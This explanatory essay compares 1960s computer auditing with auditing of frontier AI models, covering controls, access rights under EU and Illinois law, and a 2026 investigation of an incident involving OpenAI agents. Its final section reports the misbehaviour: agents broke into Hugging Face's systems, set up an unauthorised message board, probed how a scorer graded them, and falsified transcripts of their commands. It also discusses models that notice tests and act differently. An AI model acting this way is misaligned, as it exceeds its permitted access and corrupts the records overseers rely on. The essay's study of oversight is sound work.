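The review of controls probably carries over best. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats a system card, the developer's description of a model and its risks, as the counterpart of a financial statement. It treats the developer's safety and security measures as internal controls, whose effectiveness auditors should assess. The evidence would be familiar to an accountant. If a developer's rules require a safety test before every release, the auditor can look for the dated results, find out who approved the release, and check whether that person had the power to refuse.

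It is less clear what the auditor can conclude from this evidence. A company that reconciles its cash every day is less likely to misstate it, and auditors have long experience of how such controls fail. A signed safety review presumably makes a dangerous release less likely too, but it is much harder to say by how much.

Fine-tuning has no obvious counterpart in early computer audits. An auditor in 1968 had no reason to alter a client's payroll program to find out what else it could do.

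### Reading rules and reading weights

Someone reading a payroll program was reading rules that a person had written. No single weight in a language model is such a rule. Weights are more like object code, except that object code was translated from source code that a programmer understood.

AI developers write source code, but it mostly specifies how to train and run the model. Casper and colleagues count it as outside-the-box information. Reading it may reveal a mistake in the training procedure, but not everything the model learned.

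Reading a payroll program was slow, but a competent reader ended up knowing what the program did. Today's interpretability tools have produced small and uneven gains in experiments, and none of them gives users a list of the model's rules. This difference weakens the case for inspecting AI systems more than any other difference does, at least for now.

Auditors cannot read a model's weights, but they can use them to test the model more rigorously, by calculating attacks or fine-tuning it. White-box access in 2026 is therefore useful mainly because it allows a better test deck, whereas a 1960s auditor who asked for the source code wanted to read the program's logic.

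### Judging answers that have no right answer

Employee 318 should have received $138.00 before deductions, and anyone with the time sheet and the union contract could confirm it. Some answers from an AI model, such as solutions to arithmetic problems, can be checked the same way. But there is no agreed correct answer against which to check a summary of a political debate or a reply to someone who asks whether to leave a job.

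Some figures in financial accounts are estimates, such as the number of customers who will never pay, and an auditor can only judge whether they are reasonable. But accountants had agreed principles for making that judgment, while AI auditors often have to decide what would count as a failure before they can look for one. Cen and Alur set this problem aside by assuming that someone has already chosen the criteria.

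Auditors can sometimes judge a system's answers as a group even when no individual question has a right answer. New York City's Local Law 144, which Cen and Alur use as a case study, requires an independent auditor to check automated hiring tools every year for unequal effects on groups such as men and women. Suppose a tool recommends 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for interviews. The auditor can report that women's success rate was 75% of men's without knowing who deserved an interview. The ratio alone does not show whether the applicants' qualifications explain the gap.

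Another solution is to hold the developer to its own rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does this for the largest AI developers. Each must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. From 2028 an auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on these frameworks, including the duty to follow its own framework. This gives the auditor something definite to check, much like comparing a program with its specification. But unlike a company audited in 1968, which could not write its own accounting principles, the developer decides how much risk is too much, so it could pass the audit with a weak framework.

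### Swapped programs and models that notice tests

A payroll program calculated pay the same way whether the card came from a foreman or an auditor. If a test was misleading, a person had caused it, perhaps by handing over the wrong program or, like Bennett, by adding an instruction about a particular account. Auditors could protect themselves by making surprise requests and checking on the people who looked after the programs.

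AI auditors need similar precautions. A company could let them test one version of a model and sell another, or change the model the following week. Casper and colleagues add that someone who can only query a system cannot study its filters separately from the model. If the system refuses a dangerous request, the model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked the exchange. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief would get the model without the filter.

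None of these precautions helps if the model recognizes a test and behaves differently, which can happen without anyone at the company intending it. An unannounced visit may catch a dishonest programmer, but a model may still detect from a question's wording that an auditor wrote it.

This gives O'Neil's approach an advantage it did not have in the 1960s. Records of ordinary use show what a system did when nobody was testing it. They are probably the best evidence that a model behaves as well in use as it did in the auditor's tests, but they reveal a harmful answer only after someone has received it.

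### Refusing an auditor

A financial auditor could decline to give an opinion on a company's accounts if the company refused to show important records. This was a serious threat because other people wanted the opinion, and sometimes the law required it. *Auditing of AI* (2024) dates modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament passed a law requiring directors to issue audited statements to investors.

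An AI developer that turns an auditor away has usually had much less to lose than a company that refused a computer audit, and it can also point to real trade secrets. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Experiments since then have given Google's position more support, at least for some kinds of fault, but a company's preference for the less intrusive method is still weak evidence that the method is enough.

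In the 1960s, clients such as Firth Sterling gave auditors access that few accounting firms had the staff to use. Many people who audit AI models are researchers who build the tools themselves, but they more often lack access and agreed methods for using it. Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for AI audits as of January 2024. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, written for auditors preparing for the EU's AI Act, reported that auditors were still waiting for the standard that would define how to assess a high-risk system. It said they could start anyway by concentrating on the greatest risks.

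Some of the missing methods depend on records that developers would have to decide to keep. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) quotes the accounting scholar Michael Power's description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable." Tax rules helped make computer records auditable in 1964, when the IRS told companies to keep every transaction traceable.

AI auditors may find it harder to stay independent than accountants did. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Enron and Wirecard, whose accounting scandals showed how an auditor's judgment can suffer when the auditor relies on a few large clients. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a firm that specialized in auditing them could hardly avoid the same dependence.

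### Who may see what

By October 2026, some developers could no longer lawfully refuse all outside requests for access. Since August 2, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 of the Act lets it request access through an API or other technical means, and mentions source code but not weights. A developer that refuses can be fined. The Act does not give these powers to independent auditors acting alone.

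Illinois will give auditors a legal right of access from January 1, 2028. The audit requirement applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

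The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The provision does not mention model weights. Because the auditor's task is to judge compliance, a developer could argue that documents, test results and interviews are enough. An auditor might reply that nobody can judge a safety test without repeating it. The Act does not settle the question.

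The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls and describe what information the auditor reviewed, so readers should be able to tell whether the auditor tested the model or only reviewed documents. The public will see a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copy to protect trade secrets or security. *Outsider Oversight*, which compares audits in fields such as finance, health and the environment, concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make anyone accountable for algorithms, and stresses that outsiders need to participate effectively.

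The Illinois Act requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." Accountants have spent decades writing standards of that name. If the developers of AI audits do not agree on standards of their own before 2028, auditors may have to rely on accounting standards not designed for AI models. Illinois will also accept compliance with a federal law or standard in place of its own, if that law or standard includes audits at least as strict. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees state laws like this one as an emerging national standard for transparency.

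Other arrangements are voluntary. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that developers engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of their tests and risk reports. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On September 29 six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls and an external auditor. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that withheld a document from its auditor would violate the accord but would not be acting illegally.

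### What OpenAI's records let METR establish

One investigation in the summer of 2026 shows what outsiders could learn when a developer invited them in. In July, AI agents (models that can take actions with software) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI, while OpenAI was testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI let three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigate the break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access in detail.

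The researchers worked in OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with them on seven questions. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

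They therefore worked mainly from an audit trail. OpenAI gave them the messages from a board that the agents had set up without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. From these, the researchers established that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how an automated scorer would grade their tasks. The researchers could not have learned any of this by questioning another copy of the model, and probably could not have learned it by examining the model's weights.

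OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Equity Funding's auditors similarly had to use a list of loans that the client had prepared. After the researchers noted the limits of this selection, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The researchers then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Davis's payroll auditor had used the same technique to trace paychecks back to time sheets.

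The transcripts were not entirely reliable. In about 7% of them, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The agents tried this because they wrongly believed the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. The cases METR found were small and easy to spot, but it could not rule out others that were better hidden. In the 1960s a programmer with a key to the tape library might have falsified its records, whereas here the systems under investigation had falsified the records of their own actions.

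The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the researchers gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. The model made mistakes, often accepted the agents' own account of what they were doing, and might have given deliberately false answers without the researchers noticing. An auditor who used a client's program to print the client's tape had a milder version of this problem.

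OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. METR wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR accepted no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators in had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its findings. An accounting firm that wants to keep a client is under similar pressure, though it also has a fee to lose.

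The largest gap was in scope. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, partly after July 13, and the researchers could not investigate that. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said this was probably more important for understanding how serious the incident was, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. A financial auditor facing such a restriction could have withheld an opinion. METR listed what it had not examined and confined its conclusions to the seven questions.

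METR wants outside investigators to have considerably more access than this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks they should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behavior. A more thorough investigation would also involve retraining a model without parts of that data to see whether the behavior disappeared. At OpenAI, the researchers could interview staff and read most of the transcripts.
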